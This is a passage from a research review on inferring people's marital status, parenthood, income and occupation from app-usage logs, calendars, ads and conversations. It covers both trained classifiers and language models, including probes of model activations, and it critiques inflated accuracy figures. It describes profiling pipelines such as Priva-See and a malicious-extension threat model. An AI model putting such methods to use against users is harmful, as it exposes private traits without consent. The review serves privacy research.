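*Predicting Socio-Economic Levels of Individuals via App Usage Records* (2019) reports a much higher score, an accuracy of 84.3%. Ren, Mai and colleagues had a week of app records from China Telecom for 660 people in Shanghai, and took each person's occupation from their profile on Sina Weibo, a social network. They sorted the occupations into four levels, with lawyers and scientists in the highest, police officers and translators in the next, nurses in the third and hairdressers in the lowest. The records also showed which mobile-phone mast each person was near, so the classifier used visits to rich and poor districts as well as time spent on different kinds of app.

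The 84.3% score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new people, and it does not measure whether they own anything. About 75% of the people were in the second level, so always guessing that level would be about 75% accurate. The classifier at first did something close to this, putting most people from the first and third levels in the second. Ren and colleagues then used SMOTE, which creates artificial people by blending the data of real ones, until all four levels were the same size. The lowest level grew from seven real people to about 500. They describe doing this before they divided the data for testing. If so, about two thirds of the people in the tests were artificial, and many were blends of people in the training data.

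### Marriages, births and moves

An app may be better evidence of a recent change in someone's life than of a situation that has lasted for years. Couples use wedding-planning apps for a few months before the wedding, and a pregnancy app is useful for less than a year. Frey, Xu and Ilic (2015), in *Reality-Mining with Smartphones*, tried to detect such changes from records of which apps people had installed over the past year and when. These records don't show whether or how people used the apps.

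The researchers advertised a personality test on Facebook in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The test was an Android app that read the installation record and asked people which of several life events had happened to them in the past six months or would happen in the next six. Of the 2,008 people who filled in the questionnaire, 77% were women and more than 70% were under 30. The researchers took half of those who had answered both questions and chose keywords for each event from the names of apps installed by people who reported it. They then flagged anyone in the other half who had an app with one of these keywords in its name. For a first child the keywords were "pregnant" and "baby", for marriage "wedding", "marriage" and "love", and for a first apartment "real estate".

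The researchers published percentages, from which it is possible to calculate the number of people behind them. There were 896 people in the test half:

| Event | People with the event | People flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First apartment | 199 | 113 | 42 | 37% | 21% |
| First car | 100 | 35 | 8 | 23% | 8% |
| Marriage | 59 | 62 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| First child | 58 | 26 | 13 | 50% | 22% |

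Marriage was nearly undetectable. Of the 62 people flagged, 56 had reported no recent or coming marriage. The keyword "love" may partly explain these errors, since it also appears in the names of dating apps and games. A first child was much easier to detect. Half of the 26 flags were correct, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from 30% to 70%.

The accuracy figures are higher, at 87.8% for marriage and 93.5% for a first child. But most people had neither event, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 93.4% and 93.5% accurate, respectively. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would be useless despite its high accuracy. They emphasize precision more, because banks and insurers don't want to spend money advising the wrong customers.

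The study also came closer than any other to inferring home buying from ordinary phones, but the researchers dropped the event because there were too few cases to train on. Only 1.8% of people had bought a house in the past six months, and another 1.8% expected to in the next six. A first apartment is a poor substitute for a home purchase, since most participants earned less than €1,500 a month and many were probably renting.

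Some errors came from the questionnaire, which let people choose only one event from the list. Someone who had married and had a baby in the same half-year had to leave one out, and a correct prediction of the omitted event would have counted as a mistake. Frey and colleagues also expected machine learning to find more useful apps than their hand-picked keywords did, including ones with no obvious connection to the event.

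### What a positive answer is worth

Suppose that a classifier is right about 72.5% of married people and 72.5% of unmarried people, in line with Malmi and Weber's overall accuracy, and that somebody uses it on a group where 20% are married. Among 1,000 people:

- 200 are married, and the classifier calls 145 of them married.
- 800 are unmarried, and it wrongly calls 220 of them married.

It calls 365 people married and is right about 145, or 40%. The result changes with the share of married people:

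| Share who are married | "Married" answers that are right | "Unmarried" answers that are right | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 91% | 80% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 61% | 80% | 63% | 61% |

The last row has the same share of married people as Kalimeri and colleagues' full sample. The classifier's accuracy is 72.5% in every row, but in the first row, calling everyone unmarried would be more accurate. An "unmarried" answer is fairly reliable in that row, but it adds little to what anyone would guess without the classifier.

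The calculation assumes the classifier makes errors at the same rate in every group. But a group where only 20% are married is likely to be young, and a classifier that treats signs of youth as evidence of being unmarried will miss many of the married people in it.

Frey and colleagues' result for a first child shows how strong the evidence must be when a trait is rare. People who had the event were 14.4 times as likely to be flagged as people who didn't. The researchers cite a guideline under which any ratio above 10 is a "large and often conclusive" increase in likelihood. But only about 6.5% of people had the event, which is odds of about 1 to 14. Multiplying these odds by 14.4 makes them about even, so about half of the people flagged would not have had the event.

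### Why published scores may be too high

The choice of participants, like the use of balanced samples, is a reason to expect worse results in practice. Kalimeri and colleagues excluded people who had visited fewer than 30 different websites from their browsing analysis because predictions for them were unstable. Cai and colleagues invited only people who had been active on Alipay for more than a week. These decisions are sensible in research, but a company profiling all its customers would have to include those who leave few traces.

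Volunteers may also differ from other people. Cai and colleagues invited more than 38 million people to share their data, and fewer than 1% agreed. The researchers found that the group matched national statistics on the traits they measured, but people who agree to share everything with a payment company could still use its services in unusual ways. Paid panels have a similar problem. The apps that helped Kalimeri and colleagues' classifiers predict moral views and values included Shopkick and Ibotta, which reward people for shopping. People who sell their data for a small payment probably like such apps more than most people do, so patterns that depend on these apps may not hold in other groups. The participants also knew they were being recorded, and Kalimeri and colleagues could not tell whether this changed the participants' behavior.

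A classifier used outside a study can also become outdated, because it learns from the apps that are popular at the time, and some of them do not last. *Real World Longitudinal iOS App Usage Study at Scale* (2019) found that a few apps stay popular on iPhones while others, such as games, have shorter lives. It also found that about 90% of iPhone users open only 14 to 18 apps a week, so a week's log may give a classifier much less information than the month of data that the American studies used. Frey and colleagues add that developers may change how they name their apps, which would defeat a method based on keywords. Anyone who relied on a classifier for years would have to keep collecting new labels to retrain it.

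Each country would also need its own labels. Zillow and Walmart, two of Malmi and Weber's signs of marriage, are of little use in Shanghai, and Frey and colleagues' keywords were mostly German. Cai and colleagues argue that their findings apply to other super-apps because food-delivery mini-apps, for example, are much alike on all of them. Someone could therefore plausibly build a similar classifier elsewhere. But Cai and colleagues tested their own network only on Alipay, and it identifies mini-apps by Alipay's internal numbers, so it would not work on another company's data without changes.

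Shared phones are harder to assess because these studies give each phone or account one set of traits. If a husband and wife share a phone, its log may contain the dating app he used before they met and her pregnancy app, and a classifier has to give one answer for both people. But sharing can also make an inference easier. A parent who lends the phone to a small child every evening may be easier to identify as a parent than one who never does, because a childless adult is unlikely to have many games for toddlers.

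## How a language model infers the same traits when asked

The classifiers described so far had to learn from people whose traits the researchers already knew, though Cai and colleagues needed only 200 such people. A language model can attempt the same inference *zero-shot*, meaning without labelled examples of the task. Someone gives it the records as text and asks, for instance, whether the phone's owner is likely to have children. The model's answer draws on its training text, which contains a great deal about baby monitors, schools and mortgages.

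### Turning records into text

A usage log is a table, and the first step is to write it out in words. Zhang, Kojima and D'Alfonso (2024), in *AWARE Narrator and the Utilization of Large Language Models*, describe a program that does this. It takes the tables recorded by AWARE-Light, a research app for Android, and turns each row into a line with the time, the type of data and a short description in English. It then sorts all the lines by time. In this format, part of the invented log from the first section would become:

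- 06:12 | applications | Opened the app Baby Monitor
- 07:38 | applications | Opened the app School Messages
- 20:45 | applications | Opened the app Mortgage Lender

These lines show when an app was opened but not how long it stayed open, so a reader has to estimate the duration from the lines that follow. The program also logs when the owner installs or removes an app, which could help a reader estimate the date of a pregnancy or wedding.

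Some inference already happens during the conversion. The program labels as "home" the place where the phone recorded the most locations between 20:00 and 04:00. For a nurse who works nights, that could be the hospital. The resulting text, which is given to the language model, doesn't indicate that "home" is a guess.

AWARE-Light can also record locations, calls, nearby Wi-Fi networks, the text of notifications and what participants type, although they can mask some of this. Its records therefore contain much more than a usage log does, and a result based on them might depend little on app usage.

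The alternative is to condense the data before writing them out. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on predicting mood with language models used daily figures such as total time in apps, missed calls and hours at home. *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features* (2024) takes this approach with university students. Daily totals may be enough to predict mood, but a total for all apps would not show that someone uses a baby monitor app or a mortgage lender's app.

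A line for every event keeps these names but produces a lot of text. Someone who opens apps 100 times a day would generate 3,000 lines a month from app use alone. To predict how a student had felt over a week, Zhang and colleagues first had a language model summarise each day, then gave the seven summaries to a model. Such a summary could easily leave out three minutes in a mortgage lender's app, because the model writes it before being asked about property.

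### From app names to a conclusion

The next step is to recognise what each app is for. Malmi and Weber's classifier represents ClassDojo as a column of ones and zeros, and it can learn the column's relevance only from the marital status of the app's users. A language model's training text probably included the name, along with the fact that teachers and parents use the app to exchange messages. The model can use this clue even if no study participant ever installed ClassDojo. Rare apps and apps from other countries are therefore less of a problem for a language model than for a classifier, as long as people have written about them.

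A model fails to recognize an app when its name is obscure or misleading. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o phone records from a university student who had opened an app called Assistive Ball. The app is probably a floating button for shortcuts, which some Android phones come with. In one answer GPT-4o took it as a sign that the student might need assistive technology, and in another as a sign that the student was "tech-savvy".

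The model then combines the clues. In the invented log, for example, the school's messages make it less likely that the baby monitor was for a relative's child staying the night. Nobody has fitted the clues' weights to data from real users, so how much each clue counts depends on what the model has learned about such apps and about families in general.

A language model also has to get the base rate from general knowledge. A classifier's intercept reflects how common marriage was among the people in its training data. A language model may be able to estimate roughly how many adults are married, but it can't determine from the log alone whether the phone belongs to a student or came from a sample of pensioners. Zhang and colleagues told the models that their records came from a university student, which helps in inferring marriage and parenthood but makes GPT-4o's conclusion that the student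 had an "academically focused" routine less impressive.

Finally, the model states a conclusion and, if asked, gives reasons. The reasons can reveal a mistake that a probability alone would not. GPT-4o concluded that the student used the phone for navigation because the phone had recorded a continuous stream of locations. But AWARE-Light collects locations whether or not anyone is looking at a map, so GPT-4o had mistaken the researchers' measurements for the student's behaviour. A model could make the same mistake with a usage log that includes the logging app itself. However, the stated reasons don't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and it can give a plausible explanation for a lucky guess.

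Anyone can ask the same language model about marriage, children and traits that no survey has covered. Each new question takes only a new sentence, whereas a classifier needs a new set of labels for each new trait.

### A trial on one student

Zhang and colleagues compared some of the models' conclusions with the student's own answers to two questionnaires. They used three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested all nine combinations of summary writer and predictor. The models rated the student's depression, anxiety and stress on a scale from "normal" to "extremely severe".

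| | Student's own answers | Predictions too low | Predictions right | Predictions too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | normal | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Anxiety | mild | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Stress | mild | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Only one of the 27 predictions was right, though most were off by one step. The models may have overestimated the student's problems because they had learned that late nights and constantly checking the phone can go with anxiety, but gave too little weight to how common both are among students. They did better on the second questionnaire, where they rated ten feelings, such as "determined" and "ashamed", from 1 to 5. Of their 90 ratings, 53 matched the student's. But most people report little shame or fear in an ordinary week, so a model could have got many of these ratings right without the data.

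One week of data from one student is far too little to measure accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues present their work as a demonstration. They did not ask about marriage, children or property. They also consider it an open question whether the models' psychological insights are true.

### Earlier work on online posts

Research on inferring traits with language models began with things people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to infer eight traits, including relationship status. The best model was right about 85% of the time. The researchers got the correct answers by having people read the comments and work out the traits, so the test mostly covered traits that a careful reader could find. Comments also contain much more explicit information than app-usage logs, such as a mention of "my husband."

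According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, this attracted attention because the models automate profiling people from untidy data, which used to take so much expertise that few could do it on a large scale. Somebody still had to find the useful parts of what people post, since most of it has nothing to do with their personal traits. AutoProfiler (2025), a successor to Staab and colleagues' method, uses several language models that work together to search a pseudonymous account's activity for those parts and build a description of its owner.

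### Priva-See: inferences from people's own phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, the source of the "Ultrasound" example in the first section, tested such inferences on the phones of 465 American adults. The researchers, most of them at Harvard University, built a system called Priva-See to imitate what an advertising company could do with data that people let an app see. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid each $15.

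Priva-See collected no usage logs and no lists of installed apps. Its data were:

- up to 5,000 contacts
- up to 5,000 calendar events, including reminders on iPhones
- the phone's current location, but not where it had been before
- ten photos, which the app chose because they seemed likely to reveal something, favouring screenshots and pictures the owner had marked as favourites

The system first cleaned the data, for example by converting coordinates into street addresses. It then gave the data to two of Meta's openly available Llama models, one for photos and one for everything else, with instructions to infer sensitive facts about the user. The models handled each kind of data separately. The system then picked five of the resulting statements per person, aiming for ones that were sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate. The process took under three minutes on average.

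About a quarter of the statements were about location, 17.4% about money, 11.3% about relationships and 2.2% about children. Participants rated the accuracy of their five statements on a five-point scale. They rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and chose the middle of the scale for the remaining 3.6%.

These figures cover all topics together, so they don't show how often Priva-See was right about marriage or parenthood.

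#### What it got wrong

The researchers also sorted participants' explanations of what was inaccurate, both in the statements and in the reasons that the models gave for them. These were the commonest kinds of error:

| Error | Share of inaccuracies |
|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about income | 33.3% |
| Right fact, wrong time | 18.7% |
| Right fact, wrong person | 11.9% |
| Reliance on an incorrect fact | 10.3% |
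| Wrong assumption about age, race, gender or similar | 8.6% |
| Misread name, abbreviation or title | 4.5% |

A third of the errors came from assumptions about income. One cause was judging people by their neighbourhood's average, which made anyone living in a rich area seem rich. The choice of participants probably made this worse. About 28.7% of them earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population according to the researchers, so guesses of a middling income would be too high more often than usual. But judging people by their neighbourhood would also misjudge a tenant in an expensive district in any sample. App data could cause a similar error if a model treated a brokerage app as proof of wealth.

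Mistaking past facts for current ones matters especially for marriage. One participant explained that they had been involved in something "but no longer am". A calendar can contain a wedding anniversary from before a divorce. Installed-app lists can also be out of date, but a usage log shows when the owner last opened each app.

In any of these records, it is harder to avoid attributing a relative's traits to the user. From photos of someone standing next to a horse, Priva-See concluded that the user probably owned or rode one, but the person in the photos was the user's daughter. Another participant wrote, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." Both errors reveal something true about the household, and the researchers call such statements "accurate-adjacent" because they would still be valuable to an advertiser. An advertiser may not care which spouse has the money, but it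 would matter a great deal to a lender assessing the wife.

Participants felt somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate statements but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some liked having their income overestimated, but one participant who described themselves as broke worried that the tax authorities or "some home invader" might make the same mistake.

#### Why 48.8% is not a classifier's accuracy

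The 48.8% is not comparable with Malmi and Weber's 72.5% for marriage, so the difference doesn't show that language models are worse. Adding the "somewhat accurate" statements doesn't make the figures comparable either, so it doesn't show that the two are about equal.

A classifier has to predict the same trait for everyone, whereas Priva-See selected which traits to infer. Suppose that 400 people in a group of 1,000 are parents, and a system mentions children only when it finds a school event in someone's calendar. If it does so for 50 people and is right about 45 of them, participants would rate 90% of its statements about children as accurate, even though it missed 355 of the 400 parents. Cai and colleagues' network could also withhold predictions when its confidence was low, but they reported how often it made a prediction and how accurate it was when it had to make one for everyone.

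Many of the statements are also hard to get wrong. Almost a quarter were about the user "or someone close to them". One participant rated as accurate a statement that the user or somebody close to them had a child with a genetic condition. Many people with enough friends and relatives could agree with that. Other statements combine several claims. One described the user as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income who probably had dependents. A single rating can't show which of these claims was right, and someone who rents a suburban house with two children might reasonably choose "somewhat accurate".

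There is no majority baseline either. Showing participants statements written about a stranger and counting how many they rated as accurate could provide a baseline. The 48.8% would look much less impressive if they accepted 30% of those statements than if they accepted 5%.

The researchers compare their result with that of large data brokers, which correctly identified people's gender and age group together 24.4% of the time. This comparison has the same problem in reverse, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question. The researchers also argue that their accuracy is a lower limit on what a large company could achieve, since they used only ten photos, a few processors and models without special training. More data and better models would surely produce more correct statements, and much stronger models have come out since. But a company that wanted to know whether each of its customers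 owned a home couldn't discard every customer for whom the model produced no good statement.

### The closest tests to a usage log

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a language model can infer marriage, parenthood or property from a phone's usage log. The study with the most similar data, by Cai and colleagues, used a classifier. The most similar language-model study, *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), predicts students' scores on a loneliness questionnaire from phone data that include app use, screen use, battery level and movement. Giving the model one example with a known score reduced its errors by up to 42% compared with zero-shot predictions. Possibly the model could already link habits to loneliness but lacked information about students' typical scores. Examples might help less with marriage, which is a simpler yes-or-no question.

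In three other studies, researchers inferred traits without training on labelled people. Like a usage log, the records they used contained many small traces of behaviour, most of which revealed little on their own.

#### Adverts people saw

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) studied what a malicious browser extension could reveal about people by recording the adverts they see on Facebook. They used 435,314 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, who had installed a browser plug-in that recorded the adverts and had answered a questionnaire about themselves.

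Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the work in three steps. It described each advert in words, noting the brand and the type of product. It then went through the adverts from each visit to Facebook and summarised what they suggested about the user. Finally, it predicted six traits from all of a user's summaries together. The baseline always gives the commonest answer in Australian population data:

| Trait | Gemini's accuracy | Baseline |
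|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% |
| Age (seven groups) | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 3.1% |
| Income (twelve groups) | 9.1% | 9.3% |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look because the volunteers were unlike the Australian population. The gender baseline always predicts "female" and is right 36.5% of the time, so 63.5% of the people in this comparison must have been men. A baseline that always predicted "male" would reduce Gemini's lead from 38 percentage points to 11. The baseline for party preference is even less useful because it always predicts a party that hardly any of the volunteers supported.

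Gemini's guesses about age were off by 0.85 age groups on average, compared with 2.04 for the baseline. Gemini was no better than the baseline at picking the right income group, and classifiers also have difficulty with income. Chen and colleagues did not test whether Gemini could infer marital status or parenthood.

They also shuffled the order of each user's visits to see whether it mattered. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.0% for age and from 74.9% to 70.4% for gender, but hardly changed for education, employment or party preference. So most of the information was in which adverts people saw. If the same is true of apps, a language model might do nearly as well with a list of the apps someone used as with a full usage log. However, the times in a log show daily routines, which the order of visits to Facebook does not.

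Newer models did better at gender. On a sample of 100 visits, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60%. Six people who looked at the same adverts averaged 73.7%. No model got more than 14% of incomes right.

Facebook shows adverts to the people it predicts will respond, so a language model that infers a user's age from many adverts for retirement homes is partly recovering Facebook's own guess. An app-usage log contains no such guesses, but it records what the person chose to do, which may be better evidence than the adverts they were shown.

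#### Places people went

Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *HiCoTraj*, inferred age, income and education from records of movement. Each record gave the name of a place, the type of activity there and the times of arrival and departure. Like a usage log, it shows what someone did and when, and a model has to recognise what each name stands for. The researchers wrote out each person's week in words, added summaries such as the average number of activities on weekdays and at weekends, and took a language model through three stages:

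1. It listed facts, such as the types of place the person visited and at what hours, without interpreting them.
2. It described the person's habits, such as how much they seemed to spend and how regular their routine was.
3. It chose an age, income or education group. For income, it first rated five kinds of evidence, including shops and transport, then gave its answer with a confidence score, reasons and alternatives.

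They tried this with two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B:

| Trait | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 44.2% | 36.6% | 25.0% |
| Income (six groups) | 29.3% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Education (five groups) | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20.0% |

Xie and colleagues do not give the majority baseline, but they report that the models were less reliable on the smaller groups, so some of the models' success may come from favouring common answers.

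Leaving out the first or second of the three stages made little difference to accuracy for income, which fell from 29.3% to 28.9% or 29.0%, roughly 20 fewer correct answers among 6,000 people. Xie and colleagues value the stages partly because they make the model's reasoning visible. But if the answers are almost as accurate without a stage, the reasoning the model writes in that stage may have little to do with how it reaches correct answers.

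The 6,000 people were also simulated. They came from NUMOSIM, which its creators describe as a synthetic data set, although the abstract of *HiCoTraj* refers to "real-world trajectory data". In simulated data, income affects movement only in the ways the simulation allows. The study therefore shows that the method runs and produces sensible-looking answers, but it can't show how well a language model would infer a real person's income. *Where You Go is Who You Are* (2025) also predicts personal traits from travel records, but first uses a language model to help infer why people made their trips.

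#### AI tools people used

The record most like an app log comes from *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which partly tests whether the AI agents someone uses reveal their occupation. These agents are versions of a chatbot set up for one purpose, such as finding research papers or drawing diagrams, so a list of them ranked by use resembles a ranked list of apps.

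The researchers used O\*NET, an American database that breaks 923 occupations down into tasks, to match each agent on the list to the work activities it could help with. No language model read the list. An agent counted as evidence for a group of occupations if it supported activities typical of that group and less typical of others. The method then added up the evidence from all of a person's agents, giving the most weight to the ones they used most. This is close to what a language model is supposed to do with apps, except that the knowledge comes from a database and the arithmetic is explicit.

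There were 12 occupation groups, and the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right group was among the top three. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| People | Number | Right group in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in occupations where language models are most useful | 3,306 | 73.9% |
| Simulated, in all occupations | 5,538 | 58.9% |
| Real | 49 | 69.1% |

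The simulated users are weak evidence because the researchers generated them from O\*NET and then used O\*NET to guess their occupations. The real users are a fairer test, but there were only 49 of them, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. They had all used AI agents before, so their mix of jobs may also have been unusual. Accuracy improved when the method had more agents to work from, much as Malmi and Weber's classifier did better for people with 100 apps than for people with 20.

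Occupation is probably easier to infer this way than marriage. People use software-debugging tools because of their work, and a database lists what each kind of work involves, but there is no equivalent database of what married people do. Some activities, such as reading a school's messages, are characteristic of parents. Fewer are characteristic of homeowners, since tenants also pay bills and adjust thermostats. A language model would have to use its general knowledge to connect such activities to these traits, and no published test shows how well it can do this from app names and times alone.

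## Whether a language model infers traits nobody asked about

The studies in the previous section, including Priva-See, set out to infer traits. An assistant usually gets a different kind of request. Suppose it can read the invented log from the first section, with the baby monitor and the school's messages, and the phone's owner asks for ideas for Saturday. Nobody has mentioned children. An *unprompted inference* is one that a model makes when neither the user nor the developer asked for it, and three different things could count as one here:

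- *Encoding*: after processing the log, the model's internal numbers contain enough information to tell that the owner has children.
- *Use*: that information changes the answer, so the assistant suggests a zoo and not a wine bar.
- *Statement*: the assistant writes "since you have young children", either in its reply or in the reasoning it produces beforehand.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. The internal numbers may contain the information only because the log does, in the way that a photocopy of the log would, and the model may never draw on it. An assistant can suggest the zoo without mentioning children. And if someone asks it outright whether the owner is a parent, it may work out the answer on the spot, which doesn't show that it had done so before the question. (An assistant designed to keep a profile of its user is another matter, since its developer has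 asked for such inferences.)

### What probes can read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each layer of the network updates these numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on the activations to test what they encode. It is often a logistic regression, like Malmi and Weber's classifier, but its inputs are activations instead of ones and zeros recording which apps a person used.

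In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024, not the team that studied Facebook adverts) used probes to read four user traits from Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had no suitable conversations from people whose traits they knew, so they had language models generate 13,900 conversations. For a male user, for example, they told the models to write a conversation that reflected the user's gender.

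The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the first, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same with another trait, after the user's last message and read the activations at the end of that sentence. For the second, they read the activations at the end of the user's message itself. These are the accuracies on conversations left out of the training, at whichever layer worked best:

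| Trait | With the added sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender (two groups) | 94% | 91% |
| Education (three groups) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 97% | 95% |

The second column is the relevant one for unprompted inference, because its prompts leave out the added sentence, which is practically a request for the trait. The scores are almost as high without that sentence. Socioeconomic status is the closest of the four traits to property, and the study did not cover marriage or children.

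#### The reanalysis

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this accuracy was available from the text alone by training a classifier on n-grams (short sequences of characters or words) instead of the language model's activations. The classifier was 92–98% accurate, and did as well with only the user's side of the conversation. All the scores in the first column are within the classifier's margin of error, and all those in the second are below its scores.

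This result undermines the argument that the probes' accuracy shows LLaMa2Chat has an internal "user model". If word counts are enough to identify an invented user as wealthy, activations computed from the same words would probably be enough too, whether or not the model had inferred wealth. Garg writes that the accuracies can "neither establish nor rule out" a user model, because the conversations were written to reveal the trait.

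Some of the word classifier's success also came from wording patterns particular to the models that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90%.

The reanalysis does not affect another part of the original study, in which Chen and colleagues changed the model's activations while it was answering, pushing them towards one group or another. For each trait, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, then had GPT-4 judge which of two answers belonged to which group. When the second kind of probe set the direction of the push, GPT-4 was right 93–100% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, the model told a user asking about travel to Hawaii that there were no direct flights, although it had offered some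 before the push.

So these activations can affect answers. However, the researchers altered the activations deliberately and chose questions whose answers were likely to change as a result. The experiment doesn't show how often the model's inferences about a user affect its answers when nobody alters the activations.

#### Real users, and what the model takes them for

Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six messages, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Always answering "adult, female, university" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a university degree, 11 were women, and at least 17 were in the "adult" group, from 18 to 64. The probes' accuracy did rise as people wrote more, which a fixed answer's would not, but the test gives little reason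 to think that the probes would work on the general public.

One male participant kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The probe's reading apparently matched how the model was treating him, even though it got his gender wrong. Someone worried about privacy would mainly want to know whether the inference is true, but the quality of the answers depends on what the model infers about the user, even when it is wrong.

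Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied this second question directly. They gave three small models about 58,000 texts, some of them real conversations and some adversarial prompts, and asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained probes to predict a model's answers from its activations after the conversation alone, before any question. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones:

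| Probe trained on | Score when users state the trait or hint at it strongly | Score on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented messages with such cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A probe that recognises a trait someone has announced can therefore fail to recognise one the model has guessed, which is another reason not to extend the results from invented conversations to real ones. The better probes predict the model's answers rather than the facts, so 0.70 doesn't mean the model was usually right. The model also had to choose its answers from a fixed list, which for income was low, middle or high, with no "unknown" option. Garg's objection applies here too, since a classifier trained on wording might predict the same answers.

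Holmov and colleagues could also change the models' answers by pushing along the direction they had found for a trait. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about that trait, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. It also changed 37% of the answers about other traits, so it was imprecise. In their example, travel advice shifted towards cheaper options when they changed the user's inferred income from middle to low. Their 13 traits did not include marriage or parenthood.

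### Marital status in real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies to test marital status. It uses two collections of real English conversations between language models and paid participants who had reported their own traits. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom had been told to discuss something controversial or related to their values. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States, most of which start from a ready-made question. Only PRISM includes marital status, and neither covers parenthood or property.

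The researchers first asked Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to infer seven traits from each PRISM conversation. For marital status it had to choose between never married, married, divorced and widowed. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, mostly controversial ones. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is the same as accuracy when every person gets exactly one answer:

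| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

For marital status, Kimi scored slightly below the majority baseline. It beat random guessing, which would score 25, mostly by choosing "never married" very often. It beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, and it might have done better with reasoning on.

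Since Kimi might encode more than it can state in its output, the researchers also examined activations, though they could do so only for two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe for each trait on every layer, and in some later layers the probes beat the baselines for nearly every trait. But the scores were low. With all groups included, the best macro-F1 for any trait was around 40 out of 100. With two groups of equal size, such as married and never-married people, the best was around 70, where guessing gives about 50. English proficiency was the easiest trait to predict.

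The probes did only modestly better than the baselines, even though they learned from labelled examples, which Kimi did not have. This suggests that the conversations contained little information about these traits. Even the modest improvement may come from the topics people discussed. Unmarried participants discussed job searches more often than others did, so a probe that detected only that topic could predict marital status better than guessing.

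#### Topics affect advice more than traits do

To study how models use the traits they infer, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a new question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers. They used 50 questions in each of five areas: government benefits, medical care, law, politics and what salary to ask for. Gemma, Llama and a third model, Qwen3.6 27B, answered them.

The answers often differed between groups by more than chance would explain, but the differences were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most two answers in 50 differed. Marital status was among the traits that made the least difference. Individual conversations had far larger effects, moving the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

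The researchers then used regression to find which features of a conversation predicted the advice. They tested the participants' traits and the text's emotions, politeness, readability and topic. Topics were generally the best predictors. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work.

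They also compared pairs of users directly. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two people:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds between $173 and $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds between $4 and $25. These figures are averages over all the traits, so they don't isolate marriage.

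But different groups choose different topics. Younger participants talked more about job searches, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. The topic acts as a proxy for age in these answers, even if nothing in the model represents the user's age. When the researchers added topic to the regression, the influence of the participants' traits typically fell by about 15%.

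They also told two of the models to reflect on biases from inferred characteristics and to be fair to every group. The number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 for political answers and from 15 to 14 for benefits, but stayed at 18 for salaries. An instruction not to favour a group may have little effect on a model that is responding to the topic rather than the group.

#### What this means for a school app

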